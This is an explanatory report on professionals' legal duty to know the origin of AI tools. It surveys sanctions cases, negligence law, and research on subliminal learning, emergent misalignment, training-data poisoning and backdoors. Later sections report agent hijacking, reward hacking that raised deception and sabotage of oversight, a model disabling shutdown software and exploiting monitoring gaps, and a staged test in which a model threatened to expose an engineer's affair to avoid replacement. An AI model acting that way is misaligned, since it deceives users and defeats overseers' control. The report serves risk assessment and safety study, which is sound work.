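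In *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), the Alabama Supreme Court dealt with a lawyer who cited nonexistent cases in two briefs. He represented two grandchildren who were appealing after losing a dispute over family trusts. The other side pointed out the nonexistent cases in his opening brief. In a footnote to his reply, he apologised for trusting an AI research tool and promised not to repeat the mistake, but he cited two more nonexistent cases in the same footnote.

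The court dismissed the appeal. It ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 for the other side's fees and costs, plus double the costs of the appeal, and referred him to the state bar. Another lawyer must sign anything else he files in that court. The court relied on an appellate rule that requires arguments to cite legal authority, a rule against frivolous appeals, and its inherent power. McCool, writing for the majority, said the root of the problem was lawyers' failure to check their work, not AI itself. The opinion does not name the AI tool. Justice Cook added that a lawyer might one day be incompetent for *not* using AI, but would still have to verify every case.

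The Alabama State Bar received both referrals. It treats due diligence on tools as part of competence, so it could ask these lawyers how they chose theirs, although neither court suggested that it do so.

California's disciplinary cases also concern verification. Mohebbi and Brewer report that the State Bar emailed all its lawyers about hallucinations in March 2026 and publicised three discipline matters in April. Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) reports that all three concern fabricated citations in court filings. In one, a lawyer admitted culpability over a motion in a proposed wage-and-hour class action, and the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition* provides for an actual suspension. In Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, the bar's chief trial counsel,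 George Cardona, says that failing to confirm a filing's accuracy can cause real harm "regardless of the tools used."

In an earlier California case, a Los Angeles lawyer accepted discipline for briefs full of invented quotations (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*). The State Bar Court found that he had "recklessly and with gross negligence failed to perform legal services with competence." The wording follows California's Rule 1.1, which punishes incompetence only if it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A California lawyer who once forgot to ask a vendor about its base model would probably not have broken the rule, even if a careful lawyer would have asked.

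### How many cases, and which tools

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Not every case led to a sanction, because Charlotin includes decisions that ended in a warning and a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

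The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Recent figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, the choice of model affects a lawyer's risk of sanctions, even though courts have shown no interest in which model lawyers use. But a lawyer can test whether a newer model invents fewer cases without knowing its lineage.

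Court records seldom identify the tool. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 listed the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", and 117 named one. About 57 of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. A product's name does not show which model it was running at the time, so these records can't be used to compare base models.

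Courts have not excused lawyers who blamed specialist products. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal research service Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court responded that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that supports this caution, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering.

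In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the Fifth Circuit fined her $2,500 without deciding which had produced the errors. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and "disclose its source." Of these decisions, *Lnu* comes closest to requiring lawyers to identify the tool, but a lawyer could presumably comply just by naming the product.

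### Health privacy settlements and a vendor's accuracy claims

HHS has penalised the two HIPAA failures that a clinic using Wardnote would be most likely to commit, which are sharing patient data without a business associate contract and failing to do a thorough risk analysis. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 after it gave a contractor the X-ray films of about 17,300 patients without such a contract. North Memorial Health Care in Minnesota paid $1.55 million the same year, after a thief stole an unencrypted laptop from an employee of a company that handled its patients' data. North Memorial had no business associate contract with the company and had not done a thorough risk analysis. HHS began a series of cases focused on risk analysis in October 2024. The first was a $90,000 settlement with an Oklahoma ambulance service that had suffered a ransomware attack.

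None of these cases involved an AI model. All three ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how far a risk analysis must go. A clinic that sent recordings to Wardnote's vendor without a contract would break the same rule the orthopaedic clinic broke, whichever model the vendor rented.

The enforcement action that came closest to addressing lineage was against a vendor, Pieces Technologies of Dallas. The company used generative AI to summarise hospital patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged, under the state's consumer protection law, that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years it must explain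 what its advertised accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about the type of data or models used to train its products.

That last term binds only Pieces, which must tell hospitals part of its products' lineage whether or not they ask. The Attorney General urged hospitals to consider whether AI products are appropriate for them, but took no action against those that had bought this product.

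No reported American judgment is known to hold a doctor or hospital liable for relying on a generative AI tool. Writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found only about fifty tort decisions on physical injuries linked to software of any kind, including some from outside medicine. In a proposed class action filed in California in November 2025, a patient accuses Sharp HealthCare of using a note-writing tool like Wardnote to record consultations without proper consent, so the dispute is about data rather than the model.

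### How negligence law could create the duty

Courts can find a business negligent for omitting a precaution that no rule mentions and few competitors take. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs nearby had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The owner argued that tug operators did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

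A client could make the same argument about lineage. Emailing the vendor costs less than a radio did, so a whole profession might be careless if nobody in it does so. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, the experience of other tugs had already proved that the precaution worked. The client would need comparable evidence, such as law firms that asked about a model's origin and avoided a loss because of the answer.

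Courts also defer more to custom when they judge professionals. A juror can decide whether a tug needs a radio, but usually needs an expert to explain how a competent surgeon operates. The American Law Institute's restatement on lawyers requires the competence and diligence "normally exercised by lawyers in similar circumstances." The Institute's newer text on medical malpractice leaves juries more room to find a whole profession too lax.

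The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had not tested her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Washington's supreme court held them negligent as a matter of law because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts elsewhere have followed the decision. Even in *Helling*, everyone agreed that the test would have detected the disease.

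A client might avoid the professional standard by arguing that buying software is an ordinary business decision. Courts already treat some hospital failures, such as a broken bed rail, as ordinary negligence that can be proved without a medical expert. Asking a supplier which base model its product uses takes no legal skill, so the argument has some force against a lawyer who never asked. It has much less force against a lawyer who asked but misjudged the answer, because deciding whether Redmargin suits a client's contracts does take legal skill.

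Hospitals are more exposed to liability because they owe patients duties separate from their doctors' duties. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that these include taking reasonable care to maintain safe equipment and select competent doctors. The patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the problem.

*Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981) illustrates the "should have known" standard. A Wisconsin hospital gave a surgeon operating privileges without investigating his application. Other hospitals had denied or restricted his privileges, and he later injured a patient during hip surgery. The state's supreme court held the hospital responsible for what it would have learned from a reasonable investigation.

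An injured patient could compare a model's lineage with that surgeon's record. The comparison is weak if the hospital could have learned only the base model's name, because the surgeon's record contained judgments by people who knew his work. Published test results showing that a model deceives its users would be much more like that record. If a court treated the model as equipment instead, the patient would also have difficulty, because courts generally don't hold hospitals liable for defects that a reasonable inspection would have missed.

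### A client harmed by a concealed defect

Suppose someone tampered with Redmargin's base model so that the tool never flags unlimited liability in contracts from one supplier. A small firm tests the tool on old contracts from other suppliers, gets good results and stops reading every contract in full. A client signs a contract with the affected supplier and later owes it $400,000. The client sues the firm for not investigating the model.

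The client must first persuade the court that a competent firm would have asked about the model. It must then prove that the inquiry would have revealed the defect, that the firm would have responded by reading the contract or dropping the tool, and that the client would have obtained better terms or refused to sign. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that clients who sue their lawyers over a business deal must prove they would have done better without the lawyer's negligence.

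*Ibach* shows how such a claim can fail even when a lawyer's work was plainly deficient. Justice Sellers objected to dismissing the appeal as a sanction, but he would have ruled against the grandchildren anyway because he found no error in the lower court's decision. If they sued their lawyer, he could reply that a perfect brief would have lost too. Disciplinary bodies don't need proof that better work would have changed the outcome. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, genuine cases supported the lawyers' arguments, but the judge called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions.

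Whether asking would have revealed the defect depends on who knew about it:

| Who knew of the defect | What the firm would have learned by asking | The client's claim against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, which would have admitted it | The defect itself | Strong, if a competent firm would have asked |
| The vendor, which would have lied | A false assurance | Weak, though the vendor may be liable for fraud |
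| Outside researchers, who had published a warning about the base model | The model's name, which would have led to the warning | Depends on whether a competent firm would have looked it up |
| Only the person who tampered with the model | The model's name and an honest assurance | Very weak |

A concealed defect will usually fall in the second or fourth row. The client could reply that a competent firm would also have had the model tested, but would then need an expert to show that an affordable test would have found the problem.

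The uncertainties also add up. If a juror thought each of the three events was 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three would have happened would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Courts usually ask only whether each element is more likely than not, without multiplying the probabilities, so this client might still win. But the firm's lawyers would point out how much of the case was guesswork.

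Negligence law also generally limits liability to harm from the risks that made the conduct careless. If the firm should have asked about the underlying product only to protect confidentiality, one of the grounds for Oregon's advice on such products, its failure to ask would not make it liable for a missed clause.

The client could argue more simply that the firm should have read the contract. The clause was on the page, so the client would not have to prove anything about the model. The firm would answer that its tests justified reading less, as ABA Opinion 512 allows. A claim about lineage therefore adds to the client's case only where relying on the tool was otherwise reasonable, and in those cases the firm has the most evidence that it took care.

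### What the absence of cases can show

Lawyers and doctors who ignore the lineage of the AI they use have so far run little visible risk of punishment, and anyone trying to enforce a duty to know it would have no precedent to cite. The lack of cases doesn't prove there is no such duty, because courts can rule only on disputes that reach them.

Fake citations are unusually easy to catch because they appear in public documents, and an opponent with a reason to look can check them in minutes. Justice Mendheim, writing separately in *Ibach*, called opposing counsel "the first gatekeeper" against this kind of misconduct. Contract review has no such gatekeeper, because the other side benefits when Redmargin misses a clause. The client may not discover the loss for years. If the client then complains, the firm's insurer may settle privately, and nobody may ever find out which model was involved.

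Charlotin's database covers only hallucinated content, so a penalty for failing to investigate a model would appear there only if the case also involved invented material. The remaining errors may also be getting harder to see, because they can look like an ordinary lawyer's poor judgment. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

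There may also be no cases because lineage seldom causes harm that a careful check of the output would miss. Court records are equally consistent with undetected harm, since most don't name the tool. Deciding between the two explanations requires direct evidence of whether a model's origin and training change what it does.

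## Experiments on whether a model's origin and training change its behaviour

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from reading the training data. In controlled experiments, models have picked up preferences from lists of numbers, and a model trained on bad car-repair advice has suggested robbing a bank. Government testers have also found large differences between models from different developers, although these don't correspond closely to the developers' countries. None of these studies measured how often a tool like Redmargin misses a clause or a tool like Wardnote drops an allergy, so applying the findings to products takes some inference.

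### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student developed the same preference for owls, although a buyer who read all of its training data would have found no reference to them. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

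The effect is strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same model, and Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which changes its answers about animals and, slightly, the numbers it produces. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, and if it is a copy of the same model, that shift also makes it prefer owls. A different model represents owls differently, so imitating the numbers does not give it the preference.

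To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place. Students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Shifts taken from OLMo, an unrelated model, made it harder to predict the numbers generated by Alibaba's Qwen.

A shared base model greatly helps a teacher model pass a preference to a student, but it is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small research models and varied how closely teacher and student were related. They trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference, then counted how many of the other students were more likely than every control to name the target animal.

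| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the figures in the last row are well above chance. But the drop from the first row to the others is the clearest experimental evidence that lineage predicts something about behaviour.

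Redmargin's vendor could run into this effect without knowing it. Suppose it needed more practice contracts and had another fine-tuned version of the same base model write them. If that version had a hidden flaw, reading and filtering the contracts might not keep the flaw out of Redmargin. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which the same process transferred backdoors, which matter more to a law firm than a preference for owls. To detect this risk, the firm would have to ask which model wrote the vendor's training examples, as well as which base model the product uses.

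Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and it usually faded when the model's standing instructions changed. One group of student models, trained under Qwen's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given those instructions and in 12.9% when given none, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while retraining all the weights, but in a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

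These limits are less reassuring for Redmargin's customers than they sound. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a small vendor may well use it. A vendor also has good reason to fine-tune its model with the same instructions the finished product will use, and those are the conditions under which Nief and colleagues usually found the strongest effect.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested the effect of training on bad professional advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each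 of several fields, including health and law, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers for each field.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 open-ended questions. Copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, which the researchers defined as showing malicious intent towards humans or promoting illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested the bank robbery when the researchers asked it for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

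Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. That comparison matters because further training on any data might weaken a developer's safety work. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the same point about harmless versions of these data sets, and reports that other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in several model families.

More recent experiments have measured how often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, with questions outside that field. Of the 1,344 answers from each model, 26.8% were misaligned after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky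 financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The starting model may also affect the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which answers would be misaligned from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. This gives vendors reason to examine a base model before fine-tuning it. It doesn't much help their customers, who would need access to the weights to do the same.

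Redmargin's vendor is unlikely to cause this by accident. It trained on several thousand contracts that people had annotated, mostly correctly. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the share of incorrect ones. When they fine-tuned on data written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. They also used about 200 good examples to reverse the damage from training on insecure code.

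One of their results is more worrying for vendors that build agents. Some developers train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, and an agent can earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models trained this way on real coding tasks deceived more and did more to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. Rewards could cause the same problem in a vendor's legal agent even if its training documents were all accurate.

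### False content planted in training data

Outsiders can also corrupt a model's training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that medical models are exposed because developers train on public text and clinical researchers build on one another's published models. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that planting false medical text in even a minute fraction of the training data made models more likely to repeat harmful errors. The corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not have detected the problem by comparing benchmark scores.

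In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. A bigger training set therefore did not appear to dilute the effect of planted text. However, their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and one that quietly removed allergies from medical notes could be harder to create.

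Attackers can also tamper with a model after its first training. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed this by altering finished models in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines attacks made through fine-tuning. Further training by an honest vendor may not repair the damage. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that backdoors they had installed could survive standard safety training.

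These findings bear on whether a clinic should "reasonably anticipate" tampering under HIPAA. They show that tampering is possible and can last, but they come from researchers' demonstrations and do not show how often anyone attacks the models behind real clinical products. A hospital that downloads weights from an unknown account has grounds to anticipate tampering, but the grounds are much weaker for a clinic that buys Wardnote, whose vendor rents a model directly from a large developer. Knowing the developer's name would not reveal planted text, since the developer may be unaware of it.

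### How far these results carry over to products

Many of the experiments on subliminal learning used small models and light fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which proposes a way to block the effect, tested a single seven-billion-parameter model and notes that this follows the existing literature. Model size limits the evidence on emergent misalignment less, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time.

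A bigger obstacle is that the researchers tested models on tasks unlike Redmargin's. They asked models to name a favourite animal or say what they would do as ruler of the world. Redmargin's users ask it to find risky clauses, under instructions that leave little room for opinions, and its document search supplies real precedents. The published experiments don't show whether the instructions and search would suppress a trait that appears in open conversation or only hide it until an unusual contract brings it out.

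The experiments support asking the vendor whether it tested the model for honesty and safety after fine-tuning it, since the base developer's tests don't cover the fine-tuned version. The experiments provide much less support for rejecting a product because of its base model, since the same base model became misaligned or stayed aligned depending on what the researchers trained it on next.

### Government tests of models by developer

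In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

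CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Hijacking matters more to lawyers than jailbreaks do, because opposing parties write many of the documents that a legal agent reads.

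By the summer of 2026, another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. A buyer who had rejected GLM-5.2 because of DeepSeek's results would have misjudged it.

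The GLM-5.2 comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' extra safeguards on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' hosted services might give different results. The comparison is still fair for a vendor choosing between renting an American model and running a Chinese one without any filters.

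Both the testers and the developers have a stake in the results. CAISI's 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Buyers who rely on a developer's system card should allow for a similar gap between the developer's figures and independent results.

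Third-party testing is also available from within China. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

An official evaluation of a base model can also test skills unrelated to a professional's work. Harvey built its legal model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A law firm that traced Tenet to Kimi K3 and looked up this assessment would learn almost nothing about how well Tenet reads a contract.

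### Country, training and host

Country of origin predicts political slant better than it predicts security. In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the slant remained when testers ran the weights themselves, so it did not come only from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

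CAISI also found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. This slant is irrelevant to a doctor dictating a knee examination, but it could matter a great deal to an immigration lawyer who uses a model to summarise Chinese-language evidence for a Uyghur client's asylum claim. CAISI asked direct questions and did not test summaries, but that lawyer would still have good reason to find out which model the tool uses.

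The label "Chinese model" may also leave out part of a model's training history. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in a joint advisory on distillation (September 2026) that six Chinese developers trained on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six include Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models Harvey and Thomson Reuters have built on. If the agencies are right, some of a Chinese model's behaviour may come from an American one.

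Subliminal learning through numbers would probably be weak in these cases because the Chinese and American models do not share a base model. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated model families through ordinary text, even after filtering.

No government test has held training constant and changed only the model's country of origin. Such a test seems hard to devise, because a country's laws and politics affect a model through its developer's training choices. A professional who wants to predict a model's behaviour should therefore look for tests of that model and use its country of origin mainly as a hint about what to test.

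The choice of host raises separate problems. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a political document from the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that DeepSeek's own service sends Americans' data to China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that running the weights elsewhere avoids this. But doing so does not remove any slant in the weights, and whoever runs the model must supply any filters that the developer's service would have applied.

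In November 2026, two congressional committees warned in a report on their joint investigation that companies adapt and rename Chinese models and pass them into other products, each "carrying the original model's training and behavior" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The experiments support the weaker claim that a renamed model can keep its parent's traits. But fine-tuning can also add or remove traits, as Wang and colleagues did with a few hundred examples.

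### Doctors who received wrong advice

A professional could argue that the source of an error doesn't matter if someone catches it. Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check filings, whichever tool they used, and a doctor who corrects every mistake in Wardnote's draft has protected the patient. This depends on professionals noticing mistakes when they check, and several studies have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice.

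The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
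| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the whole image and were trained to read it, yet even the most experienced got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The researchers simulated the AI, and its error rate of 12 in 40 may be higher than a real product's, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. A better product might make fewer bad suggestions but leave its users less alert to them.

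*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The review adds that users defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations from the software do not reliably help. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

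Language models seem to have the same effect, though the evidence is more limited. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a first answer, saw a model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not fix this. The uncertainty around the result is very large, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

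*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

There is no known comparable trial of lawyers. The sanctions cases show that some lawyers don't check at all, but not how many errors lawyers miss when they do check.

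Over-reliance weakens the claim that checking is enough, but it does not by itself support a duty to know a model's lineage. Knowing which company trained the model would not have helped a radiologist misled by a wrong suggestion to read the mammogram better. A famous name might even have increased over-reliance, since the experiment began by giving readers reasons to trust the system. Changing how people check is the more direct remedy. For example, the doctor could write down the allergies before opening Wardnote's draft.

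### Defects that a careful reader would still miss

The stronger reply to the objection concerns defects that even a perfect reader could not find in a single output. For Redmargin and Wardnote, what a reader can see depends on the kind of defect:

| Defect | Can a careful reader see it in one output? | What would reveal it | How lineage would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented court decision | Yes | Looking up the decision | Hardly at all |
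| A missed liability cap, or a dropped allergy | Only by going back to the contract or the consultation | Comparing the output with its source | Fine-tuning data may show where to expect gaps |
| A steady slant for or against one group | No | Comparing many similar cases | It suggests which slant to look for |
| A backdoor | The effect perhaps, the cause no | A full check of an affected document, or specialist testing | It shows who could have altered the model |
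| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Often not, if the final document looks right | Activity logs | It leads to published safety tests |

A slant is hard to see because each output can be defensible. Suppose Redmargin flags the indemnity clause as risky in 50% of contracts from American suppliers and in 60% of equally risky contracts from Indian ones. Each flag would look reasonable to a lawyer reading it alone. The firm would need nearly 400 contracts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Facchini's method with startup pitches would usually need fewer because it compares a document with an altered copy of itself, but someone must first suspect a particular slant.

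Even a large test can miss a backdoor. If one contract in 5,000 contains the wording that triggers it, a test on 100 contracts has about a 2% chance of including such a contract. A lawyer who reads every contract in full would still catch a clause the model missed, but one who reads less because the test went well, as ABA Opinion 512 allows, probably would not.

Checking the output works least well for agents, because an agent may do harm before there is a document to check. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported on a Chinese safety group's evaluation of DeepSeek's latest model. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but during long tasks it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. If a legal agent did something similar while preparing a memo, the memo might contain no errors,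 and checking it would not reveal what the agent had done.

A firm can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, but an agent with no permissions would be useless. Knowing how easily other people can hijack the model helps the firm decide which permissions are safe to grant. In late 2025, a firm could have found CAISI's warning about DeepSeek's R1-0528 in a few minutes, but it would not have known to look if it knew only the vendor's brand name and not which model its agent ran on.

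## Tests of whether a professional can discover a model's lineage

Under a reasonableness standard, lawyers and doctors are at fault for not knowing something only if a competent colleague would have discovered it. Information about a model can come from what companies publish, what outsiders infer from its answers, and what auditors learn with access to its weights. A cooperative vendor can name the base model it uses, and even a solo practitioner can detect many model changes without help. Training data and hidden objectives are much harder to discover, even for a large hospital.

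### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The 2024 average was 58, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the researchers revised the indicators and the list of companies.

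Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Publishing a model's weights does not solve this problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish weights, yet their transparency scores averaged only 30.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. A hospital that cared most about training data could therefore look for products built on IBM's models. But the scores quickly go out of date. They cover Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. The index also leaves some developers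 out. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is the base of Harvey's legal model, was not among the 13 companies scored.

System cards are the main public evidence on alignment properties. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025) that 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses showed signs of deception, compared with 4.8% for o3. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a staged scenario in which the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The model did this in 84% of trials when the scenario implied that its replacement shared its values.

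Both companies published unflattering results, which is some reason to trust the cards. But each company chose its own tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that only some let third parties test a model before release. The results also don't translate easily into clinical risk. For example, a doctor cannot use a 2.1% rate of deception across all kinds of requests to work out how often Wardnote will invent a symptom.

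Public information about approved medical devices is also limited. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. The median product earned 29.1% of the available points. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the FDA's public summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, and the average was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure. The FDA may have received much more in the confidential applications, which hospitals cannot read.

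### What the law makes developers disclose

Two laws require developers to disclose facts about training, though not always to the public. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI offered to people in the state.

| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Article 53: technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
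| Article 53: information for companies that build the model into their products, including the type and provenance of training data | Those companies |
| Article 53: summary of the content used for training | Everyone |
| AB 2013: high-level summary of the training datasets | Everyone |

Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2, 2026. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". So Redmargin's vendor might have no right to the information meant for companies like it.

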